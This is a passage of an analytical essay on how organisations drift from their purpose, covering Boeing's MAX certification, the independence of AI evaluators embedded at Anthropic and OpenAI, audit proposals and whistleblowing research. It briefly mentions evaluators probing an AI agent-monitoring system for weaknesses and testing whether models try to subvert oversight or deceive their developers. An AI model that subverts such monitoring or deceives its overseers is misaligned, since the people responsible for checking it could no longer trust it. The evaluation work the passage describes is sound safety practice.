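Delegation also had a good record. American manufacturers and regulators had relied on it in some form for decades, and between March 2009 and the Lion Air crash, accidents on US airlines killed one passenger. Those airlines made millions of flights a year, so this is far better evidence than NASA's 24 safe shuttle flights. It shows that the system as a whole worked well for aircraft already in service, but it could not show much about a new piece of software, or about having the engineers answer to Boeing, which began only in 2009.

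A committee of experts appointed by the Transportation Secretary reported in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures. It saw no reason to think that greater FAA involvement would have made the MAX safer. Even if the committee was right, those procedures let through an aircraft with a fatal flaw, which is a reason to change them.

Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once per event, and the FAA now requires simulator training. The MAX returned to service after being grounded for about 20 months. In December 2020 Congress passed a law that kept delegation but gave the FAA a say in who does the delegated work. The law also prohibited managers from interfering with the people who do it and required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information.

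In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. This was a fault in assembly, so it is weak evidence of whether the new law improved the approval of designs. In 2019 the FAA had taken over the final certification of each new MAX, and in September 2025 it began to let Boeing share that job again.

### Who lets AI evaluators in

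Boeing's engineers approved designs on the FAA's behalf, but the organisations that evaluate AI models have no such authority, and a developer can ignore their advice. Most are small non-profits, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce. Governments also test models, and NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* records the first American agreements for such testing, with Anthropic and OpenAI.

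Until recently, evaluators mostly sent questions and tasks to a model from outside and studied its replies. They could not see how the company monitored its models internally, which matters because the serious incidents of summer 2026 began inside the companies. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls for evaluators to work on site with much the same access as employees, and describes two early attempts. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents.

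AI developers decide which outside evaluators get access. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers also largely decide what evaluators test, who pays and what the public learns.

This can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company supports researchers whose views already suit it and does not interfere with their work. Suppose ten honest evaluators assessed a borderline model and four of them would pass it. A company that invites only two of those four gets two favourable reports, although nobody has lied or changed their mind.

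Evaluators differ in how they are funded. METR relies on donations and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says it accepts no payment for evaluations, though developers give it access and let it use their models for free. By contrast, Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group, and some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer.

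METR's published work is some evidence against capture. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's account of the risks from automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other things, METR objected to the sample size and wording of a staff survey. Anthropic later gave METR more access than it gave any other evaluator. An evaluator that feared losing access might have kept quiet, and a company that punished critics would probably not have given METR more access. However, an evaluator that criticises a report harms the developer much less than one that says a profitable model is too dangerous to release.

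### From the September pledges to the November contracts

In September, Altman promised to match Amodei's commitment to embedded evaluators, and said the evaluators would have "employee-like access". Both companies said that evaluators should control their own findings.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, however, cites two people familiar with the negotiations, who said that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, to protect trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions. It reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it wanted only to have confidential information removed, not to approve full texts.

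Anthropic then gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Evaluator and developer | What it examines | A condition that could affect its independence |
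|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic cannot block a report but may ask METR to remove customer data, legally privileged material or details of a model's design |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, over four months | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
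| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

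Anthropic's terms with METR come close to what Amodei promised, while OpenAI's terms fall well short of what Altman said. The founder of one AI safety group told Boise State Public Radio that no evaluator could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Apollo's team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI answered that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that evaluators can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators.

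Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but noted that none would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) was harsher, and the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. But Apollo did win a right that Boeing's engineers would have found useful. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo says it can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal.

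Employees may still hesitate to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, the researchers' former colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they say to evaluators, who depend on staff to tell them where to look.

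By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is evidence that developers tried to limit outside scrutiny, though protecting trade secrets is also a legitimate aim. No comparable evidence shows that METR or Apollo has softened a verdict to please a developer.

Better access may also make evaluators too deferential to the company they evaluate. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. Those inspectors saw a great deal, but a 2009 internal review that David Beim led for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that some had become too deferential to the banks they supervised. Six researchers who share an office with Anthropic's staff, and a worldview with many of them, could change in the way Kwak described. Rotating the researchers would help, but it would remove people who have learned how the company works.

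### Campaigners who keep score

Some organisations assess AI developers without inside access. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, asks a panel of outside experts to grade developers in its AI Safety Index. Of the seven companies graded in the July 2025 edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, and none scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people.

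The Institute campaigns for slower development, which probably influences its choice of questions. Its panel also works largely from published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. A developer that writes well about safety can therefore outscore one that does the same work privately, and a better grade might reflect only better documents. But the Institute publishes its criteria and evidence, and it has no access that a developer could withdraw.

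The Midas Project, another campaigning group, compares old and new versions of companies' policies and publishes the differences. In March 2025 it noticed that Anthropic had removed from its website a page of safety commitments made to the Biden administration. Anthropic said it still stood by them and would make this clearer. Few people would otherwise have noticed the change, but a changed page does not prove that anyone at the company is behaving differently. The group also chooses what to highlight, and it can find more changes at companies that publish detailed policies than at those that publish almost nothing.

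### Proposals for auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues, proposes professional audits with four levels of assurance. These range from a short audit with limited access to continuous checks meant to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. The levels would let a reader see how much checking supports a favourable opinion. The argument draws on auditing in other industries, and nobody has yet shown that the highest level is technically possible for AI.

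Kalkar and three colleagues propose that a public or independent body license "independent verification organisations" to carry out audits, and withdraw the licence of any that fall short. Each finding would apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use. They also want companies to pay evaluators through a fund rather than directly. All four belong to an evaluation foundation, so they work in the field they want lawmakers to support.

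The best evidence on how payment affects checkers comes from outside AI. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just inside the legal limit. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned random auditors, who were paid from a central pool and had their work checked with repeat measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the payment mattered by itself. Checking the work is also easier for pollution, because a second inspector can measure smoke from the same chimney, while there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive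 its developer.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, tried to study the problem with a simulation. They modelled six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, several funders, a regulator, a media outlet and an evaluator that publishes test scores. In an appendix on capture, the evaluator becomes a business that charges developers for each attempt at a test, publishes the best score and gives paying customers early information about what the test rewards.

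The evaluator never falsifies a result, but selling repeated attempts still inflates the scores. If a developer's results vary around an average μ with standard deviation σ, the expected best of *N* attempts is roughly:

best score ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln *N*)

With ten attempts, the formula gives about 2.1 standard deviations above the average. It overestimates the gain for small *N*, and the exact figure for normally distributed results is about 1.5, but that is still a large gain for a model that has not improved.

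The effect on the rest of the market was less clear. In 30 runs where developers followed fixed rules, the market became more concentrated under the paid evaluator, though a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in five. In each of two runs where language models made the companies' decisions, the market became less concentrated, published scores drifted slightly further from customer satisfaction, and developers spent a slightly smaller share of their budgets on safety.

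Two runs are too few to establish any of this, and Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. They also removed the usual delay in reporting private test results, to make the effect as large as possible. More importantly, the simulated evaluator runs a public leaderboard and has no competitors and no reputation to lose. The result is a reasonable warning about paid leaderboards, but it provides almost no evidence about whether METR's researchers will stay independent inside Anthropic.

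### What developers have to do

So far, almost all of this is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord that has no legal force. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that it includes a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has said its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. The accord's wording is much easier to satisfy than Altman's pledge of employee-like access.

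A California law passed in September 2026 lets evaluators apply for official recognition, but developers do not have to use them. A federal bill introduced in July would require large developers to undergo an assessment by licensed evaluators every six months, but it has not become law.

Illinois has gone furthest. Its law, SB 315, requires large developers to undergo a yearly "independent audit of compliance" with its requirements from 2028. Each developer hires its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did before the experiment. One requirement is that the developer publish a safety framework. Since the developer writes that framework, an auditor could confirm that it exists and covers the required subjects without judging whether it is strict enough. Similarly, a World Bank project can earn a good rating by meeting modest objectives that its own designers chose.

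## What the cases share, where they differ, and who noticed

In most of these cases, somebody saw that the organisation was neglecting its purpose long before anyone with power did much about it. The rows on Compartamos, OpenAI and Anthropic give the critics' view of what the success measure missed, and the companies would dispute that view.

| Organisation | Stated purpose | Success measure | What the measure missed | Who noticed early | What made it visible |
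|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPD | Replace capitalism with socialism | Members, votes, newspaper circulation | Whether the party would use its strength | French socialists and the party's own left | The vote for war loans in 1914 |
| TVA | Develop the valley and conserve its land | Power, dams, agreements with local bodies | Tenants and Black farmers left out | Its own foresters and planners, over land | Selznick's access to its files |
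| NASA's shuttle | Fly crews safely | Flights completed | Damage that had not yet caused an accident | Engineers at NASA and its contractor | Two accidents and the inquiries after them |
| Mid Staffordshire | Care for patients | Savings, waiting times, foundation status | Neglect on the wards | Patients and relatives | Death rates, a campaign and an investigation |
| World Bank | Help people out of poverty | New loans approved | Whether finished projects worked | Its own evaluators | A review that a new president ordered |
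| Compartamos | Lend to poor women whom banks refused | Borrowers and profit | The price women paid, and whether loans helped them | Muhammad Yunus and other microfinance specialists | The 2007 share sale, then a randomised trial |
| OpenAI | Benefit humanity, free of any need for financial return | Launches and revenue | How much computing power went to safety | Staff who left, including Anthropic's founders | Resignations and tax returns |
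| Anthropic | Develop advanced AI responsibly | Revenue and a place at the frontier | Whether it would accept a costly delay | Outside critics, later a departing researcher | Revised policies and the share prospectus |
| Boeing and the FAA | Approve only safe designs | Accident record, completed procedures | What MCAS could do after Boeing extended it | A Boeing pilot and a Boeing engineer | Two crashes and a congressional investigation |
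| AI evaluators | Judge developers independently | Access and published findings | Whatever they may not examine or publish | AI safety groups and journalists | The terms of the November contracts |

The success measures were mostly accurate. The SPD did have a million members, and the World Bank was lending billions. The measures also tracked things each organisation needed to achieve its purpose, so anyone who questioned them could seem to be attacking the purpose. And they were available quickly. The World Bank knows how much it has lent on the day its Board votes, but it may need ten years to learn whether a road helped anyone, and by then the manager who proposed it has probably moved on.

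### Which explanation fits which case

Six explanations recur in these cases. One is that an organisation may put its own survival first, as Michels thought the SPD did. The TVA's bargain with the farm lobby and Anthropic's decision to stay at the frontier also rested on the argument that an organisation must survive to help anyone. This explanation fits Compartamos badly, because the lender could have charged less and still stayed in business.

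An organisation's allies may gain control of it, as the land-grant colleges did at the TVA and as Microsoft and the employees briefly did at OpenAI. This does not explain the Challenger launch, where NASA pressured its contractor. If industry had captured the agency, one would expect the pressure to have come from the contractor.

Vaughan's theory of the normalisation of deviance at NASA centres on how an organisation can mistake past success for proof of safety. That mistake explains little at Stafford, where the board had no run of good clinical results to make it complacent.

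Targets and self-grading often occur together, since managers who have to meet a target usually report whether they met it. A target can distort the work itself, as when Stafford's staff moved patients so that their recorded wait would end, while self-grading distorts what other people hear about the work. The World Bank only partly fits the self-grading account, because its own evaluators recorded the decline in its projects.

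Funders matter most at OpenAI, whose investors expected it to restructure in return for their money. They matter less at Compartamos, which chose commercial shareholders when it could have had funding on easier terms, and less still at Anthropic, whose founders can outvote its investors on general matters.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is true. Surveying patients would have helped Stafford's board, but surveying tenants might have done little for the TVA, because its directors would have needed the Farm Bureau whatever the tenants said.

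### A charity that ran out of purpose

An organisation can also lose its purpose by achieving it. Franklin Roosevelt founded the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, now the March of Dimes, in 1938 to fight polio. PBS reports that by 1954 it was receiving nearly half of all American donations to health charities, although polio was a smaller threat to public health than cancer or heart disease. Jonas Salk's vaccine proved effective in 1955.

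The foundation could have closed, fought polio in other countries or taken up another cause. According to the March of Dimes' own history, it announced in July 1958 that it would now work on birth defects and arthritis, after five years of preparation that included opinion polls. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Marching to a Different Mission* says the foundation lost donations, volunteers and public support when it first broadened its mission, and recovered after it concentrated on birth defects.

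The sociologist David Sills had studied the foundation's volunteers just before this happened. A review in the Dartmouth Alumni Magazine singled out the last chapter of his 1957 book, about what happens to an organisation once it has fulfilled its function. Sills predicted that the foundation would adjust successfully because its volunteers had already made it more than a single-purpose body. He reported in a later encyclopedia article, *Voluntary Associations*, that it was still flourishing in 1967.

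Sills made a good prediction, but it was that the foundation would survive, and survival is a success measure like any other. His article has the same weakness where it compares four other associations. It counts the American Red Cross as a success partly because it grew. The Townsend Organization, which campaigned for old-age pensions during the Depression, ended up offering recreation for the elderly and selling goods to keep itself going. The article counts it as a failure, partly because members left once the Depression was over, but losing members may be the right result when the problem behind a campaign has largely gone.

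Sills distinguishes goal displacement from what the sociologist Peter Blau called the "succession of goals", in which an organisation that has attained its objectives looks for new ones. Blau explained that it does so because it must give its members incentives and justify its existence, though this doesn't show that it should carry on.

Whether a change of purpose is a failure seems to depend mainly on whether the old job still needs doing, whether the organisation announces the change before acting on it, and whether its supporters can refuse to go along. The foundation does fairly well on all three. Polio was retreating in the United States, although the virus persisted elsewhere in the Americas until 1991. The foundation told the public about the change, and donors who disliked it could stop giving, as many did. OpenAI's early donors could not take back their donations, and nobody could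 say in 2019 that its original job was finished.

It is harder to judge whether the new purpose was the best use of the money. The donors' return shows that birth defects appealed to them, but not that the foundation did more good with their donations than existing charities for heart disease or cancer would have done.

### Why failures cannot show how common failure is

Almost every organisation in the table is there because something went wrong or somebody said it had. These cases can show how an organisation loses its purpose but not how often this happens. Even if every failed organisation had graded its own work, that would be evidence against self-grading only if healthy organisations did it less.

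Having six explanations to choose from makes the problem worse, because one of them will usually seem to fit. Suppose each explanation appears to fit 30% of perfectly healthy organisations, independently of the others. The share of healthy organisations that at least one explanation appears to fit is then:

1 − 0.7^6 ≈ 88%

A critic who went looking for signs of drift would find them nearly everywhere.

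The American printers' union stayed democratic for decades, but exceptions like this prove only that drift is not inevitable. To estimate how common drift is, researchers need samples that they did not choose for their failures. Two studies come close to this. The wikis that Shaw and Hill studied tended towards oligarchy as they grew, while the microfinance lenders that Mersland and Strøm studied showed no general drift towards larger loans. Neither study measured loss of purpose directly.

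### The normalisation of deviance in AI

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) argue that AI developers are structurally predisposed to drift towards failure, even without negligence or malice. They take four mechanisms from research on accidents and illustrate them with Challenger, the 737 MAX and the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators there had for years handled minor faults with improvised workarounds. When a relief valve stuck open, contradictory readings kept them from understanding what was happening in the reactor.

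| Mechanism | Main historical example | Claimed counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure puts the burden of proof on whoever urges caution | Challenger | Competition between companies, and between the US and China, makes safety tests look like obstacles |
| The absence of disaster counts as evidence of safety | Challenger | Good test scores and uneventful releases make it harder to argue for stricter standards |
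| Division of labour keeps warnings from the people who decide ("structural secrecy") | Three Mile Island | Safety teams' findings may not reach or change decisions about releases |
| Overseers grow too close to the companies they oversee | 737 MAX | Developers write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

The last row has the best support, since even outside evaluators need the developers' permission to enter. The evidence for structural secrecy is weaker. Barkett and colleagues cite safety researchers who left and publicly complained that products came first. But the requests from Jan Leike's team at OpenAI did reach managers, who, according to *Fortune*, refused them. That is better evidence of production pressure than of warnings that never reached managers.

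Barkett and colleagues also claim that AI developers combine mechanisms that appeared separately in the historical cases. But they contradict this by blaming the Challenger disaster on both the launch schedule and false confidence from earlier flights. If past disasters also combined several mechanisms, the combination does not set AI developers apart.

They acknowledge a selection problem. They chose their cases because investigators had documented them thoroughly, and they say the cases show how the mechanisms work, "not how often they end in failure". The full evidence exists only after a disaster, so for AI developers they can offer only signs consistent with normalisation, and they accept that "consistency is not proof". The same signs would fit companies that were learning under difficult conditions. A review of 33 studies that they cite found normalisation in every industry it covered,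 from oil to health care, but researchers who set out to study normalisation will tend to choose places where they expect to find it.

Their most useful suggestion is to collect every revision of the developers' safety policies and check what happened before each one, to tell whether a company is learning or normalising deviance. Revisions should come after new information about safety if the company is learning, but after competitors' moves if it is normalising deviance, in which case they should also grow more permissive.

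Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause looks like normalisation on this test, because the company's main reason was what its rivals might do. However, Anthropic announced the change and argued for it, whereas in Vaughan's theory people stop noticing that they have departed from a standard. The test can detect that competition drove a change, but not whether the company made the concession deliberately or without noticing. The timing of a change will also be hard to interpret, since competitors' releases and new safety findings now both arrive every few weeks.

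Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, draw similar lessons from disasters including Chernobyl and Bhopal. They warn of "symbolic compliance" and of companies that perform risk management as an end in itself, which resembles decoupling. They also say the hazards behind such disasters were well known beforehand. This may be true, but investigators work backwards from an accident to the warnings that preceded it. To judge how alarming an ignored warning is, we would also need to know how many came to nothing.

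### Who exposes hidden trouble

The best figures on who exposes hidden trouble come from research on corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who began the exposure, and their answer did not always match the press's. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee the media called the whistleblower.

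Outsiders, or employees acting on their own, exposed the problem in 152 cases. The company's own managers or directors revealed it in the other 64, usually around a change of management or a financial crisis. The World Bank's frank review of its lending also came soon after a new president arrived.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17.1% |
| Short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) | 14.5% |
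| Financial analysts | 13.8% |
| Media | 13.2% |
| Industry regulators and other government bodies | 13.2% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator | 6.6% |
| Clients or competitors | 4.6% |
| Shareholders | 3.3% |
| Law firms | 3.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whom the law most clearly expected to catch fraud, together exposed no more cases than employees did. Employees had the advantage of coming across the evidence in their ordinary work, but they also had good reasons to keep quiet. In 82% of the cases where the employee's name became public, that person reported being fired, leaving under pressure or losing responsibilities.

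Money seems to encourage employees to expose fraud. When a company defrauds the US government, a whistleblower can receive 15–30% of what the government recovers. Such rewards are most likely in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The health care figure is based on only 17 cases, but Dyck and colleagues found that the difference remained when they allowed for other features of the industries.

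Auditors faced the opposite incentive. Half of those who exposed a fraud lost the client around that time, compared with about 15% when somebody else exposed it. AI evaluators paid by developers could reasonably fear the same. But auditors' share of exposures rose from 6% to 24% after the scandals and reforms of 2002, which included a stricter auditing standard on fraud. The later figure is 9 cases out of 38, and the scandals alone may have made auditors more alert. Still, the increase suggests that people who check others' work find more problems when that is clearly their job.

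In both fraud and mission drift, an organisation's reports give a false picture, and the people best placed to correct it often depend on the organisation. Dyck and colleagues could not establish that all their cases were deliberate, because companies settled without admitting wrongdoing. Some cases may have involved only negligence or mistakes.

But a fraud normally has at least one person who knows the truth, and exposing it makes the share price fall. With drift, there may be nobody who knows, and exposing it may not affect the share price. Short sellers, analysts and shareholders, who exposed nearly a third of the frauds, look for companies that are worth less than they claim. They have little reason to look for drift that makes a company more profitable. A short seller could now bet against Anthropic's shares, but would probably lose money if the company became more reckless and grew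 faster. Clients are probably more important for noticing drift than fraud, because customers can't see false accounts, but patients at Stafford could see that nobody answered the call bell.

These figures also leave out every fraud that nobody exposed. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, estimated how many there were by studying the former clients of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. After Andersen collapsed, all of these companies came under extra scrutiny. To take invented figures, suppose 3% of ordinary companies are caught in a given year, but 9% of former Andersen clients are caught under that scrutiny. If Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies, at least two-thirds of frauds elsewhere must be escaping notice. The paper's actual estimate was similar, with only about a third of frauds coming to light in normal times.

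Nobody seems to have made such an estimate for drift. Making one would require organisations to come under sudden scrutiny for reasons unrelated to their conduct, such as being chosen for inspection by lottery.

### Real dissent and assigned dissent

An organisation might try to find its own problems by appointing a devil's advocate, who argues against the favoured option regardless of their own view. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tested this in two experiments, which she describes in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

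In one experiment, people in groups of four used computers to decide together how much compensation an injured person should receive. The messages each participant saw were written by the researchers. In some groups, one supposed member argued for a much higher sum than everyone else. The arguments were always identical, but some participants believed the dissenter meant them, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Those who faced apparently real dissent considered both sides more evenly. The devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

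Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared authentic dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate on a management problem. In the first, the group did not know the advocate's real opinion. In the second, it knew that she disagreed with her own arguments, and in the third, it knew that she agreed with them. Only authentic dissent led participants to produce more and better solutions. Even an advocate who was known to believe her arguments did not have the same effect, apparently because someone had asked her to make them.

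The "authentic" dissenter was also working for the experimenters and typing from a script, so the benefit came from the group's belief that she had spoken up on her own account. This is a problem for any organisation that hires people to object. Kroll and colleagues recommend giving "curmudgeons" a recognised place in AI development, but coworkers may discount a curmudgeon's objections as part of the job, and they could do the same with a safety team's.

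The experiments were short, and nobody's career was at stake. They measured the thoughts and solutions people produced, not whether a group avoided a bad decision. Genuine dissent may make people think harder, but it doesn't give the dissenter any power. Roger Boisjoly's dissent before the Challenger launch was genuine, and his managers overruled him within the hour.

A more demanding exercise may work better than a devil's advocate. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm whose staff choose a share to buy, spend several days writing the case against it, and then answer questions. She thinks this comes close to real dissent, though that is her impression rather than an experimental result.

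### Tests to fix in advance

An organisation that wants to know whether it is drifting could commit to tests before it has anything to hide. Managers could evade all of these tests, but outsiders would spot some kinds of evasion more easily than others.

| Test | Case it would have suited | How managers could evade it |
|---|---|---|
| State which result would stop the work, and who must approve any change to that limit | Damage to the O-rings | Set a loose limit, or treat each breach as a special case |
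| Date every change to the mission or safety policy, and record whether new evidence or a competitor prompted it | OpenAI's mission statements | Cite new evidence for a change that competition prompted |
| Have outsiders survey a random sample of the people it should serve, including those it turned away | The TVA's farm programme | Define the group so that neglected people fall outside it |
| Let a third party choose the evaluators, pay them from a pool and publish what they find | Boeing's certification | Narrow what the evaluators may examine |
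| Publish how often the people guarding the purpose overruled management at real cost | OpenAI's safety committee | Count refusals of products that management had already decided to drop |
| Answer each serious objection in writing before the decision, and report three years later what became of the objector | The Challenger launch | Send form letters, or hire people who rarely object |
| Say what would count as finishing the job, and what would then happen to the money | The polio foundation | Describe the purpose so broadly that nobody can ever finish it |

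The survey would be hardest to use on AI developers. OpenAI's stated beneficiaries are all of humanity, and the worst harms it hopes to prevent have not happened, so asking a sample of people how they are doing would reveal little. These companies are better judged against limits set in advance and by their record of refusals that involved a sacrifice.

Evasion also does more damage when one group of people supplies the evidence for every test, as project teams largely did for the World Bank's ratings. Suppose that an organisation faithful to its purpose passes any one test with probability 0.9, and one that has drifted manages to pass with probability 0.5. If it passes three tests that depend on separate evidence, an observer who started at even odds should be 85% confident that it is faithful:

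0.9³ ÷ (0.9³ + 0.5³) ≈ 0.85

If all three tests rest on the same managers' figures, so that the organisation passes or fails them together, passing all three is no stronger evidence than passing one, and the observer should be only 64% confident. Using separate evidence for each test also produces more false alarms, because 27% of faithful organisations would fail at least one of the three. So a single failure should lead to an investigation by people outside the department that failed, before anyone concludes that the organisation has lost its purpose.
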